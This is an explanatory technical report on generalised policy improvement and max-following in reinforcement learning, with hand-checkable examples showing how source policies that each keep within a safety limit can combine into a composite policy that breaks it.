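# How switching between safe policies state by state can produce an unsafe composite policy

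## What does generalised policy improvement do, and what does it guarantee?

Generalised policy improvement (GPI) is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action in every situation, and GPI combines a library of existing policies, called source policies, into a new one, called the composite policy. In each situation, the agent calculates the reward it could expect from taking each possible action and then following each source policy, and it takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and proved that the composite policy earns, in expectation, at least as much as every source policy.

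The proof covers only reward. A delivery robot may also have to limit the time it spends close to people, and the composite policy can break that limit even if every source policy in the library keeps to it. How that happens depends on what GPI compares at each state.

### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, an expected reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns an action $\pi(s)$ to each state.

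The agent aims for a large return, the discounted sum of its rewards, in which the reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ throughout. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ when the agent first takes action $a$, which need not be the action $\pi$ would choose, and then follows $\pi$. So $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$.

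Ordinary policy improvement goes back to Richard Bellman's work on dynamic programming in the 1950s. It computes the action-values $Q^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$, then switches to the policy that, in each state, takes the action with the highest $Q^\pi$. The new policy is never worse than $\pi$ from any state. GPI extends this method from one old policy to several.

### Successor features

A library of old policies is mostly of use when the reward has changed and the environment has not. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods move about. To capture this they write the reward as a weighted sum of features:

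$$r(s,a,s') = \phi(s,a,s')\cdot w .$$

The vector $\phi$ records what happened in the step (which goods came off the line), and the vector $w$ holds what each item is currently worth. A task is a choice of $w$. In principle, this form can express any reward function, because a designer can always make the reward function itself one of the features. Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses the same weighted sum, where $w$ represents a user's preferences. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the common setting of that field.

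Put this reward into the definition of the action-value. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = E^\pi\!\left[\phi_1\cdot w + \gamma\,\phi_2\cdot w + \gamma^2\phi_3\cdot w + \dots\right] = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w .$$

Here $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ are the features of successive steps, starting from action $a$ in state $s$. The vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ contains the policy's successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature that the agent will collect. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on $w$. It follows the same kind of recursion as ordinary values, $\psi^\pi(s,a) = E[\phi + \gamma\,\psi^\pi(S',\pi(S'))]$, where $S'$ is the next state, so any algorithm that learns values can learn successor features.

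An agent that has stored $\psi^\pi$ can therefore evaluate an old policy on a new task with one dot product per action, without running the policy again. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a commuter who buys coffee on the way to the office. One known route has length 4, coffee rated 3 and food rated 5. If the commuter has already eaten and cares 1.5 times as much about distance as about coffee, the weights on distance, coffee and food are −1.5, 1 and 0, and the route is worth −6 + 3 + 0 = −3. If the commuter is hungry, the weight on food rises to 1 and the same route is worth −6 + 3 + 5 = 2.

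Finding good features was at first a separate learning problem. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) largely removed this problem by using the reward functions of a few base tasks as the features. A policy's successor features are then its action-values on those base tasks. If a new reward is 0.7 times the first base reward plus 0.3 times the second, the policy's action-value for the new reward is the same mixture of its two stored action-values.

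### The rule and the proof

Write $Q_i$ and $V_i$ for the action-value and value of source policy $\pi_i$ under the current reward. GPI takes, at each state,

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q_i(s,a).$$

Successor features provide the $Q_i$ with little computation, but the rule does not depend on them. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* that the two ideas are separate, and the theorem holds however the action-values were obtained.

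The commuter example shows how the rule works over several steps. There are three source policies. The first goes from home to café A and then the office, the second from home to café B and then the office, and the third from home through the park to café A, then café B, then the office. With weights of −1.5 on distance and 1 each on coffee and food, the first policy scores highest from home, so the agent sets out for café A. There it compares the policies again. The third now scores highest, so the agent goes on to café B and then the office. This is the best route for those preferences, and none of the three policies takes it from home.

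Unlike simpler forms of policy reuse, GPI compares the stored policies again at each state, so the agent's overall behaviour may not match any one of them. An earlier transfer method by Neville Mehta and colleagues also stored policies, but it picked one at the start and followed it throughout.

The theorem, for exact action-values, is

$$V^\pi(s) \ge \max_i V_i(s) \quad\text{for every state } s .$$

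The proof is short. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a) = \max_i Q_i(s,a)$, and let $T^\pi$ be the composite's Bellman operator, which takes any scoring function $f$ and replaces each score by one step of reward plus the discounted score at the composite's next action:

$$T^\pi f(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E\big[f(S',\pi(S'))\big],$$

where $S'$ is the random state that follows action $a$ in state $s$.

Apply it to $Q_{\max}$. By construction the composite's action at any next state $s'$ is the one that maximises $Q_{\max}(s',\cdot)$, so for every source policy $i$

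$$Q_{\max}(s',\pi(s')) \;\ge\; Q_{\max}(s',\pi_i(s')) \;\ge\; Q_i(s',\pi_i(s')).$$

The first inequality holds because the best action at $s'$ scores at least as high as the action $\pi_i$ would take there, and the second holds because a maximum over policies is at least as large as the value for any one of them. Averaging over the possible next states, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding the reward $r(s,a)$ preserves the inequality and turns the left end of the chain into $T^\pi Q_{\max}(s,a)$ and the right end into $Q_i(s,a)$. This is true for every $i$, so $T^\pi Q_{\max} \ge Q_{\max}$, which means one application of the operator cannot lower any score. The operator preserves order (larger inputs give larger outputs), so further applications cannot lower the scores either. Repeated application converges to $Q^\pi$, the composite's true action-value, which must therefore be at least $Q_{\max}$.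 At the composite's own action this gives $V^\pi(s) \ge \max_a Q_{\max}(s,a) \ge Q_i(s,\pi_i(s)) = V_i(s)$.

$Q_i(s,a)$ is a forecast of the return if the agent takes $a$ and then follows $\pi_i$ to the end. The agent usually doesn't follow $\pi_i$ to the end, because it chooses again at the next step, and in general $Q_{\max}$ is not the value function of any policy. This mismatch is harmless for reward, because the agent departs from $\pi_i$ only where another action scores at least as well, so the forecast can be too low but never too high. Hunt and colleagues call GPI "pessimistic" for this reason. There is no similar guarantee for other quantities the agent accumulates, because GPI doesn't compare them when choosing an action.

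### How strong the guarantee is

From each state, the composite earns at least as much as the best source policy. Suppose also that, for some pair of states, no single source policy scores highest, or ties for highest, in both. Under this mild condition, for every source policy there is at least one state from which the composite earns strictly more than that policy. If a single source policy scores highest everywhere, the others add nothing and GPI reduces to ordinary policy improvement.

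The theorem does not make the composite optimal. The commuter in the example would never go from café A to café B if no source policy already made that connection. For a library whose members are each optimal for their own task, with weights $w_j$, the 2016 paper bounds the shortfall on a new task $w$ by

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert ,$$

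where $Q^*$ is the optimal action-value and $\phi_{\max}$ the length of the longest feature vector. The 2018 paper extends the bound to rewards that the features cannot express exactly, at the price of an extra term for the mismatch. Such bounds are loose. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the leading factor is 40, so for features of length at most 1 a task only 0.1 away from the nearest solved one could lose up to 4 units of return. Errors in the action-values weaken the theorem itself as well: if each estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, the composite may fall short of the best source policy by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

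In experiments the method does much better than these worst cases. Barreto and colleagues tested it in a simulated four-room building with twelve objects of three classes, some worth collecting and some worth avoiding. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, creating a new task each time, for 250 tasks in total. The agent with successor features and GPI had an average return more than twice that of probabilistic policy reuse, another method that draws on old policies. Probabilistic policy reuse had about twice the return of plain Q-learning, which started each task from scratch.

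In a later test more relevant to safety, Barreto and colleagues trained one policy to seek coffee and another to seek food on a 10-by-10 grid, then set the weights so that coffee was good and food was bad. The composite immediately steered round the food, although neither source policy had ever learned to avoid anything. This result is welcome, but it also means that nobody could have predicted the composite's behaviour just by watching the two source policies. *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) gives a longer account of this work and uses "generalized policy updates" as the umbrella term for evaluation by dot product and improvement by GPI together.

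Textbooks also use GPI for generalised policy iteration, the alternation of evaluation and improvement that underlies most value-based learning. *Generalized Policy Improvement Algorithms* (2022) uses the full name for a family of methods that reuse data in training and do not involve a library of old policies.

### Max-following

A close relative of GPI picks a policy at each state instead of an action. Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, define a max-following policy as one that satisfies

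$$\pi(s) = \pi_k(s) \quad\text{for some } k \in \arg\max_i V_i(s).$$

In each state, the agent takes the action chosen by the source policy with the highest value there. The composite again earns at least $\max_i V_i(s)$ from every state, by the argument above with $\max_i V_i$ in place of $Q_{\max}$. Hussing and colleagues show that two max-following policies built from the same library can have different returns if they break ties between equally valued source policies differently.

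Max-following and GPI differ in which actions the composite can take. Max-following always takes an action that some source policy takes at that state, though that source policy might never have reached the state by itself. GPI can take an action that no source policy takes there, because its rule maximises over all actions, although in the commuter's case every leg of the final route happened to belong to a source policy.

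A small constructed example (own working) shows the difference between max-following and GPI. At state $s$ there are three actions. Left gives a reward of 1 and right gives a reward of 2, and both end the episode. Middle gives no reward and leads to a state $t$, where the only available action gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. One source policy goes left at $s$ and the other goes right, so their values there are 1 and 2, and max-following goes right. Under either source policy, the action values at $s$ are 1 for left, 2 for right and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for middle, since both policies take the only action at $t$. GPI therefore chooses middle, which neither source policy does.

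This is clearly the right choice for reward, but no amount of testing the two source policies from $s$ would have reached state $t$.

The case is fairly realistic. A source policy passes over its own highest-scoring action whenever it was trained for a different reward, which is the situation GPI was designed for. Ties aside, the two rules agree at a state when the highest score there belongs to an action that the corresponding source policy would take. Both theorems give the same lower bound, so they can't be used to rank one composite above the other.

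### Safety costs, limits and certificates

To state a safety requirement separately from reward, researchers add a safety cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ to the decision process. The cost is positive on hazardous steps. For example, it could be 1 for every step that a robot spends within a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. An MDP with such a limit is called a constrained Markov decision process.

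The cost-to-go of a policy is to the safety cost what the value is to the reward, namely the expected total from a given state onward:

$$C^\pi(s) = E^\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c(S_t,A_t)\,\Big|\,S_0=s\right].$$

If every episode is sure to end, we can set $\gamma = 1$ in this formula and count each hazardous step in full. The limit applies to the average over episodes. A policy with a total cost of 3 in half of its episodes and 0 in the rest has an expected cost of 1.5, so it satisfies a limit of 2 even though half of its episodes exceed it.

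A certificate is a proof or test result showing that one policy keeps within the limit from every starting state in a set $S_0$, meaning $C^\pi(s_0) \le d$ for every $s_0 \in S_0$. It applies only to that policy and to journeys that begin in $S_0$. The certificate would still be correct if the policy had a very high cost-to-go from some state that it never reaches from $S_0$.

The occupancy of a policy is the expected discounted number of visits it makes to each state and action from a given start:

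$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = E^\pi\!\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t=s,\,A_t=a\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. An agent that drives through a wet corridor at steps 2, 3 and 4, with $\gamma = 0.9$, has an occupancy there of 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656, or about 2.2. Occupancy turns both totals into plain sums. The expected return is $\sum \rho^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and the expected safety cost is $\sum \rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, so once the occupancy is known, everything about a policy's average cost is known.

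Occupancies are successor features in the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature. In the same way, a designer who includes the safety cost among the features can compute each source policy's expected cost with a dot product. The library does not contain the composite's occupancy, because the stored vectors $\psi^{\pi_i}$ describe what each source policy would do if it ran to the end. The composite is a different policy, and its successor features would have to be computed or learned separately.

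The word "safe" has two uses in this literature. In work on "safe policy improvement", an update is safe if the new policy earns no less reward than the old one, often with some stated probability. The theorem proves that GPI with exact action-values is safe in this sense. In the other sense, a policy is safe if its expected safety cost, which is summed separately from reward, stays within a limit. Suppose a composite policy raises expected reward from 10 to 12 and expected safety cost from 1 to 5, where the limit is 2. It is safe in the first sense, but its expected cost is two and a half times the limit.

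## How can policies that each keep within a safety limit combine into one that breaks it?

The best policy under a safety limit depends on both the reward and the cost, and GPI scores only the reward. In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore warn that a naive use of GPI does not guarantee that the composite policy meets its constraints. They state this in one sentence before proposing a remedy. Environments with a handful of states are enough to show how the failure happens, and they can be checked by hand. The working is this report's own except where a source is named.

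### The loop

A delivery robot works between two depots, A and B. At either depot it can "go", which takes it down a busy corridor to the other depot, or "stop", which ends the episode in a final state Z. One feature is 1 when the robot goes from A and 0 otherwise, and a second feature is 1 when it goes from B and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9. Each trip has a safety cost of 1, and the expected discounted total cost must not exceed 1.

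The designer trains the first source policy with weights (1, −1), so a trip from A earns 1 and a trip from B loses 1. The best policy is to go at A and stop at B. From A, going is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0. From B, going would lose 1 and then allow a trip from A worth 0.9 × 1, for a total of −0.1, so stopping is better. The designer trains the second source policy with weights (−1, 1), and by symmetry the best policy is then to go at B and stop at A.

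Both source policies keep within the limit from every state, and a certificate for a single policy can't cover more starting states than that. Source 1 has a cost of 1 when it starts from A and 0 when it starts from B, while source 2 has a cost of 0 from A and 1 from B.

Now the task changes, and a trip in either direction earns 1. The weights are (1, 1), and the stored successor features $\psi$ give these scores:

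| State and action | $\psi$, source 1 | $\psi$, source 2 | Score, source 1 | Score, source 2 | GPI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, go | (1, 0) | (1, 0.9) | 1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| A, stop | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, go | (0.9, 1) | (0, 1) | 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 |
| B, stop | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPI chooses "go" at both depots, so the robot shuttles between them forever. Its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and its safety cost is also 10, ten times the limit. No policy can earn more than 10 on this task, so the composite policy is optimal for reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the source policies would be unchanged and each would still have a safety cost of at most 1, but the composite's safety cost would rise to 100.

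At A the winning score comes from source 2, which by itself would stop there. The 1.9 is the forecast for a robot that goes to B, comes back to A and then stops. But when the robot returns to A, it compares the scores again, finds the same numbers and sets off again, so the forecast stop is always two steps away. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal, 2020) describes the same mismatch between forecast and behaviour in max-following and a related look-ahead rule.

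Max-following produces the same loop. At A, source 1 is worth 1 and source 2 is worth 0, so the robot follows source 1 and goes. At B the values are reversed, so it follows source 2 and goes. There are no ties to break. The source policy the robot follows always has a cost-to-go of exactly 1, which is within the limit, so checking that number at every step would never reveal a violation.

The difference between the two meanings of "safe" matters in practice. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) analyse a rule for teams of agents that switches the whole team, at each state, to the joint policy in its library with the highest value there. For a team of one, this is max-following. They prove that the rule is "unconditionally safe", meaning that it always earns at least as much as every policy in the library. The shuttling robot is safe by that definition. Zhao and Li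 make no claim about keeping within a safety limit, so their theorem is not wrong, but an engineer who read only the word "safe" could easily deploy the shuttling policy.

Hussing and colleagues give an example about reward that has almost the same structure. In an environment with three states, one policy always moves left and the other always moves right. Neither earns more than 2 from any state, however long the episode, while every max-following policy earns $H$ in an episode of $H$ steps. They use this to show that max-following can be arbitrarily better than the best source policy. If every rewarded step also has a safety cost of 1, each source policy has a total cost of at most 2, but the composite policy has a total cost of 100 in an episode of 100 steps.

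At each depot, the robot in the loop takes only actions that one of the two certified policies would also take, but it takes them too often. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives a related counterexample in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state, and concludes that safety has to be defined for policies and not for states or actions.

### The crossing

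A composite policy can also break a limit without visiting any state twice. Suppose the robot makes a single delivery over two stretches, from the start to a midpoint M and from M to the goal. On each stretch it can drive fast through a crowded hall, for a reward of 5 and a safety cost of 2, or take the slow way round, for a reward of 1 and no safety cost. Every episode ends after two steps, so the discount factor can be 1. The limit on safety cost is 2.

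Source 1 drives fast on the first stretch and slowly on the second, and Source 2 does the reverse. Each gets a reward of 6 and has a cost of 2. Driving slowly throughout gets a reward of 2, and each fast stretch adds 4 to the reward and 2 to the cost, so a cost limit of 2 allows an expected reward of at most 6, even for a policy that picks its speed at random. Both source policies are therefore optimal solutions to the same constrained task. The designer took the limit into account when training each policy, and the reward has not changed since.

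The scores are as follows:

| State and action | Score, source 1 | Score, source 2 | GPI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, fast | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 |
| Start, slow | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 6 |
| M, fast | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M, slow | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GPI chooses "fast" twice, and the totals for a complete journey are:

| Policy | First stretch | Second stretch | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
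| Source 1 | fast | slow | 6 | 2 |
| Source 2 | slow | fast | 6 | 2 |
| Composite | fast | fast | 10 | 4 |

The excess grows with the length of the route. Suppose there are $n$ stretches and $n$ source policies, each of which is fast on a different stretch and slow on the rest. Each source policy earns a reward of $n + 4$ and has a cost of 2. Both speeds lead to the same next state, so "fast" beats "slow" by 4 on every stretch. The composite therefore always goes fast, earning $5n$ at a cost of $2n$. With ten stretches, its cost is 20, compared with 2 for each source policy.

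*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a robot that has to cross a circular hazard region to reach its goal. The robot incurs a cost for every unit of time it spends inside the region. A green path and a blue path both keep within the limit, but they cross, and a robot that arrives at the crossing on the green path and leaves on the blue one breaks the limit.

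Sootla and colleagues name only that direction, which suggests that most of the hazard on the green path comes before the crossing and most of the hazard on the blue path comes after it. The two-stretch example is also lopsided, since switching at M from source 1 to source 2 gives a cost of 4, while switching from source 2 to source 1 gives a cost of 0 and a reward of only 2. Sootla and colleagues use the picture to argue that the robot has to know which path it arrived on, but the picture includes no reason for the robot to switch. In the two-stretch example, GPI makes the harmful switch at M because the rest of source 2's route is worth 5 and the rest of source 1's is worth 1.

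Max-following is less predictable here because the two source policies are tied at 6 at the start. If the robot breaks the tie in favour of source 1, it drives fast, then follows source 2 from M and drives fast again, at a cost of 4. If it favours source 2, it follows that policy throughout and stays within the limit. A tiny change in the reward can also decide which policy the robot follows at the start. If the first fast stretch earns 5.1, it follows source 1 and the composite has a cost of 4, but if the stretch earns 4.9, it follows source 2 and the cost is 2. Cheng and colleagues mention a similar example for reward, in which two policies have identical, suboptimal returns and switching between them gives optimal behaviour.

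### An action no source takes

In the loop and the crossing, every action of the composite is one that some source policy takes in the same state. GPI doesn't need even that. Consider a single decision with three actions, after which the episode ends, and a limit of 0:

| Action | Reward | Safety cost | Who takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | source 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | source 2 |
| c | 3 | 1 | GPI |

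Both source policies have a value of 1, so max-following takes a or b and incurs no safety cost. GPI compares all three actions and takes c, which scores 3. Engineers who learned the safety cost only from runs of the two source policies would have no data on c.

*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) treats GPI's freedom to choose such actions as a strength. The aim is to combine skills such as walking and grasping into behaviour that neither skill contains, and a rule that could only alternate between the two would never let the robot walk and grasp at the same time.

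In the third example, GPI would take c even if the library held only source 1, because with one policy it reduces to ordinary policy improvement. The same is true of the loop and the crossing, where with source 1 alone "go" still scores 1.9 against 0 at B, and "fast" still scores 5 against 1 at M. So the failures come partly from improving a policy for reward after it was trained for a different reward or under a limit, and the second policy is incidental.

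Max-following shows more cleanly that combining safe policies is enough to break the limit. With one source policy, it returns that policy unchanged, and the cost stays within the limit. With the two source policies of the loop, the cost rises to 10, which is over the limit, even though there are no ties and every action comes from one of the two policies.

However, max-following incurs no cost if every source policy has a cost-to-go of 0 from every state, because every action it can choose then has a cost of 0. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) relies on this kind of argument for a higher-level policy that strings together skills learned from human preferences. The paper counts a violation whenever the agent takes an action that is forbidden in its current state, so if no skill ever takes such an action, no sequence of skills does either.

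That result is consistent with the loop. The loop and the crossing need a limit above 0, so that each source policy can do a limited amount of something hazardous and the composite can add those amounts up past the limit. If the limit is 0, as when a robot must never touch a person, the source policies contribute nothing to add up. This argument doesn't apply to GPI, which can choose a forbidden action that none of the skills would take, as it does with c.

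### Whether the examples are rigged

The composite is unsafe in all three examples because the option with the higher reward is also the more hazardous one. Suppose instead that the slow route in the crossing leads through the crowd, so that "slow" has a safety cost of 2 and "fast" has none. Each source policy still has a total safety cost of 2, but the composite, which is fast on both stretches, now has a total of 0. GPI ignores the hazard in both versions.

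One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that policies within a limit always combine into a policy within that limit. The objection is about how often to expect a combined policy to exceed the limit, which depends on how reward and cost are related.

At one extreme, the cost of every step is a fixed multiple $k > 0$ of its reward. Then the cost-to-go of every policy is $k$ times its value, and the theorem on reward turns into a theorem on cost:

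$$C^\pi(s) = k\,V^\pi(s) \;\ge\; k\max_i V_i(s) = \max_i C_i(s).$$

From every state, the composite's cost is then at least as high as that of the highest-cost source policy. The loop is the case $k = 1$.

Few real tasks are that tidy, but those with a safety limit usually have one because an agent that pursued reward alone would do something hazardous. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses the term "tempting policies" for policies that break the limit and earn more reward than the best policy within it, and counts them among the major challenges of safe reinforcement learning. If a task has no tempting policies, the limit doesn't reduce the maximum reward a policy can earn.

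Where tempting policies exist, training the source policies well makes the problem worse. Suppose a source policy earns the highest return possible within the limit from the starting state, under the current reward. Any composite that earns strictly more from that state must then break the limit. This covers all three examples, including the loop, where source 1 is the best policy within the limit from A even for the new weights. The argument also extends to imperfect source policies. If the best of them falls short of the highest return within the limit by $\delta$, any composite that beats it by more than $\delta$ breaks the limit.

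For the same reason, much of GPI's gain in practice may be harmless. GPI usually reuses policies on a task they were not trained for, where they may fall far short of the best safe return. When they do, the gap $\delta$ is wide, and the composite can improve a great deal before it must exceed the safety limit. The argument is strongest when the library consists of several good solutions to one constrained task, as in the crossing.

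Reward and hazard tend to rise together when the hazard saves time or effort, such as driving faster, cutting through a crowd, carrying a heavier load or skipping an inspection. Reward tends to fall as hazard rises when the hazard also interferes with the task. A robot that slips on a wet floor fails to make its delivery, so a reward for deliveries already discourages crossing wet floors, at least if slips are frequent enough to affect the values. Reward also falls as hazard rises when the designer gives the hazard a negative weight in the new task, as in the grid where the composite steered around the food.

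Researchers who test safety methods often build the conflict into the environment. Sootla and colleagues placed a large hazard circle in front of the goal in one test environment, so that the robot had to go round it. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026), which deals with tasks written in a formal logic, uses a 4-by-5 grid with barrier states that the agent cannot escape. The barriers stand where any policy that pursues one of two specifications risks failing the other, and no policy can satisfy both with certainty. Such environments are good for comparing methods, but they can't show how common the conflict is elsewhere. The same limitation applies to the experiments of Feng and colleagues, whose constraint-aware method visited unsafe states less often than the alternatives tested in a grid world and two simulated robot tasks.

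The unsafe route also doesn't have to be the most rewarding one overall. Suppose the single decision above has a fourth action, d, which earns nothing immediately and leads to a state T, where the robot can either quit for nothing or collect 10 at no safety cost. Both source policies quit at T, because neither learned to collect. The best policy now takes d and earns 10 at no safety cost, so the task contains no tempting policy. But d scores 0 + 0 = 0 under both source policies, while c still scores 3. GPI therefore takes c and breaks the limit to earn 3, when it could have earned 10 safely.

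## How can the composite visit states in proportions that no source policy produces?

The composite policy in the loop exceeds the limit because it returns to the depots far more often than either source policy does. The occupancy $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The expected total cost is the sum of $\rho^\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same expected cost. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that occupancy determines the expected return even for policies that use the history of the episode, and the same holds with a cost in place of the reward.

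### Visits in the loop

The robot starts at A and the discount factor is 0.9. To account for the time after an episode ends, let the robot stay in the final state Z forever at no cost. Source 1 is at A at step 0, at B at step 1 and at Z from step 2 onward, which gives 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1 discounted visits to Z. Source 2 stops at once and is at Z from step 1. The composite is at A on every even step, for 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + … = 1/0.19 visits, and at B on every odd step, for 0.9/0.19 visits. These counts, like the other worked numbers that follow, are own working:

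| Policy | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to Z | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Source 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Composite | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 | 10 |

The visits in each row add up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so dividing them by 10 gives proportions. Source 1 spends 81% of its discounted time at Z and source 2 spends 90%, while the composite never visits Z. Each departure from a depot has a cost of 1, so the composite's cost is 5.26 + 4.74 = 10.

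### Why no average of the sources matches the composite

A weighted average that puts weight $\alpha$ on source 1 and $1-\alpha$ on source 2 has the visits

$$(1,\; 0.9\alpha,\; 9-0.9\alpha).$$

For any weight, this average has exactly one visit to A and at least 8.1 visits to Z. The composite visits A 5.26 times and never visits Z, so no average of the two source policies matches its visit counts.

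*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the set of occupancies that an environment allows as the occupancies of the deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and all weighted averages of these. Starting from A, the loop allows only three different deterministic behaviours, those of source 1, source 2 and the composite. (A policy that stops at both depots behaves like source 2 if it starts at A.) The set is therefore a triangle with the occupancies of these three behaviours at its corners. Averages of the two sources' occupancies lie along one side, and the composite's occupancy is the opposite corner.

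More generally, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a deterministic composite either behaves exactly like one of its source policies from the given start or has an occupancy that no weighted average of theirs can equal. Suppose some weighted average does equal the composite's occupancy. The composite takes only one action in each state it visits, so the average includes no visits to that state where another action is taken. Visits can't be negative, so every source policy with a positive weight must also take only that action there. These source policies start in the same place as the composite and take the same actions, so they reach the same states and behave exactly like it.

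In the crossing, the robot drives two stretches, and each source policy drives fast on a different one. Every policy visits the start once and the midpoint M once, so only the proportions of actions can differ. Any average of the two source policies makes exactly one fast drive per journey, while the composite makes two.

Both totals are linear in occupancy, so if every source policy has an expected cost of at most $d$ from the start, every average of their occupancies does too. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the geometric version: each cost limit adds one linear inequality to those that define the possible occupancies, so the safe occupancies form a convex set, which contains every average of its members.

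Reward is also linear in occupancy, so an average of the source policies' occupancies can't earn more than the best source policy. If a composite earns more than every source policy, measured from the start of an episode, its occupancy can't be such an average, and the sources' costs no longer bound its own. GPI is attractive because it can produce such composites, but the simplest argument for safety, that the composite's occupancy is an average of safe ones, doesn't apply to them.

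An occupancy outside the averages of the source policies' occupancies can still be safe. If the designer runs the loop's composite with probability 0.1 in each episode and source 2 otherwise, the expected cost is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, which is exactly the limit.

### Two ways to stay within the averages

The simplest way is to draw one source policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. The resulting occupancy is the weighted average of the source policies' occupancies. With equal weights in the loop, the robot averages 1 visit to A, 0.45 to B and 8.55 to Z, and its expected cost is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

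The other way is to mix actions at each state in proportion to how often the source policies take them there. Feng and colleagues use this construction, with weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1:

$$\pi_\alpha(a|s)=\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i(s,a')}.$$

With equal weights, both source policies visit A once. Source 1 goes and source 2 stops, so the robot goes with probability 0.5. Source 2 would go at B, but it never reaches B from A, so it gets no weight there and the robot always stops. The expected cost is again 0.5. Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that for any policy with memory, including one that draws a source at the start of each episode, the ratio of visits defines a memoryless policy with the same occupancy.

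The proportions are essential. Suppose the robot instead draws a source policy afresh at every step, choosing source 1 with probability 0.9 regardless of the state. It then goes from A with probability 0.9 and from B with probability 0.1, and its costs-to-go satisfy

$$C(A)=0.9\,(1+0.9\,C(B)),\qquad C(B)=0.1\,(1+0.9\,C(A)).$$

The solution is $C(A)\approx 1.06$, which is over the limit of 1. Drawing a policy once per episode with the same weights would give 0.9. So random switching can exceed the limit even when the robot ignores reward.

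A single switch can also produce such proportions. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) studies policies that follow a fixed sequence of source policies, switching to the next after a random number of steps. Suppose the robot starts at A with source 1 and switches permanently to source 2 with probability 0.5 after each step. Its first trip costs 1. If it has switched by the time it reaches B, it makes a second trip back to A and then stops. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45.

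The designer can at least calculate such a loss in advance. Thakoor and colleagues show how to evaluate these switching policies without further learning, using models of where each source policy goes from any state and action. Their method requires the switching probability to be the same in every state, whereas GPI's choice of source depends on the state. They also apply GPI to the values of these switching policies, but this produces another new policy. They give a lower bound on its reward but no bound on how often it visits each state.

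Staying within the averages controls only the expected cost. In the crossing, drawing one source policy per episode always gives one fast stretch and a cost of 2. Mixing actions in proportion to occupancy chooses between fast and slow independently on each stretch. The expected cost is still 2, but a quarter of the journeys are fast on both stretches and cost 4. Laroche and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a policy that repeats an action exactly $n$ times and then ends the episode. The memoryless policy with the same occupancy ends the episode after a random number of steps.

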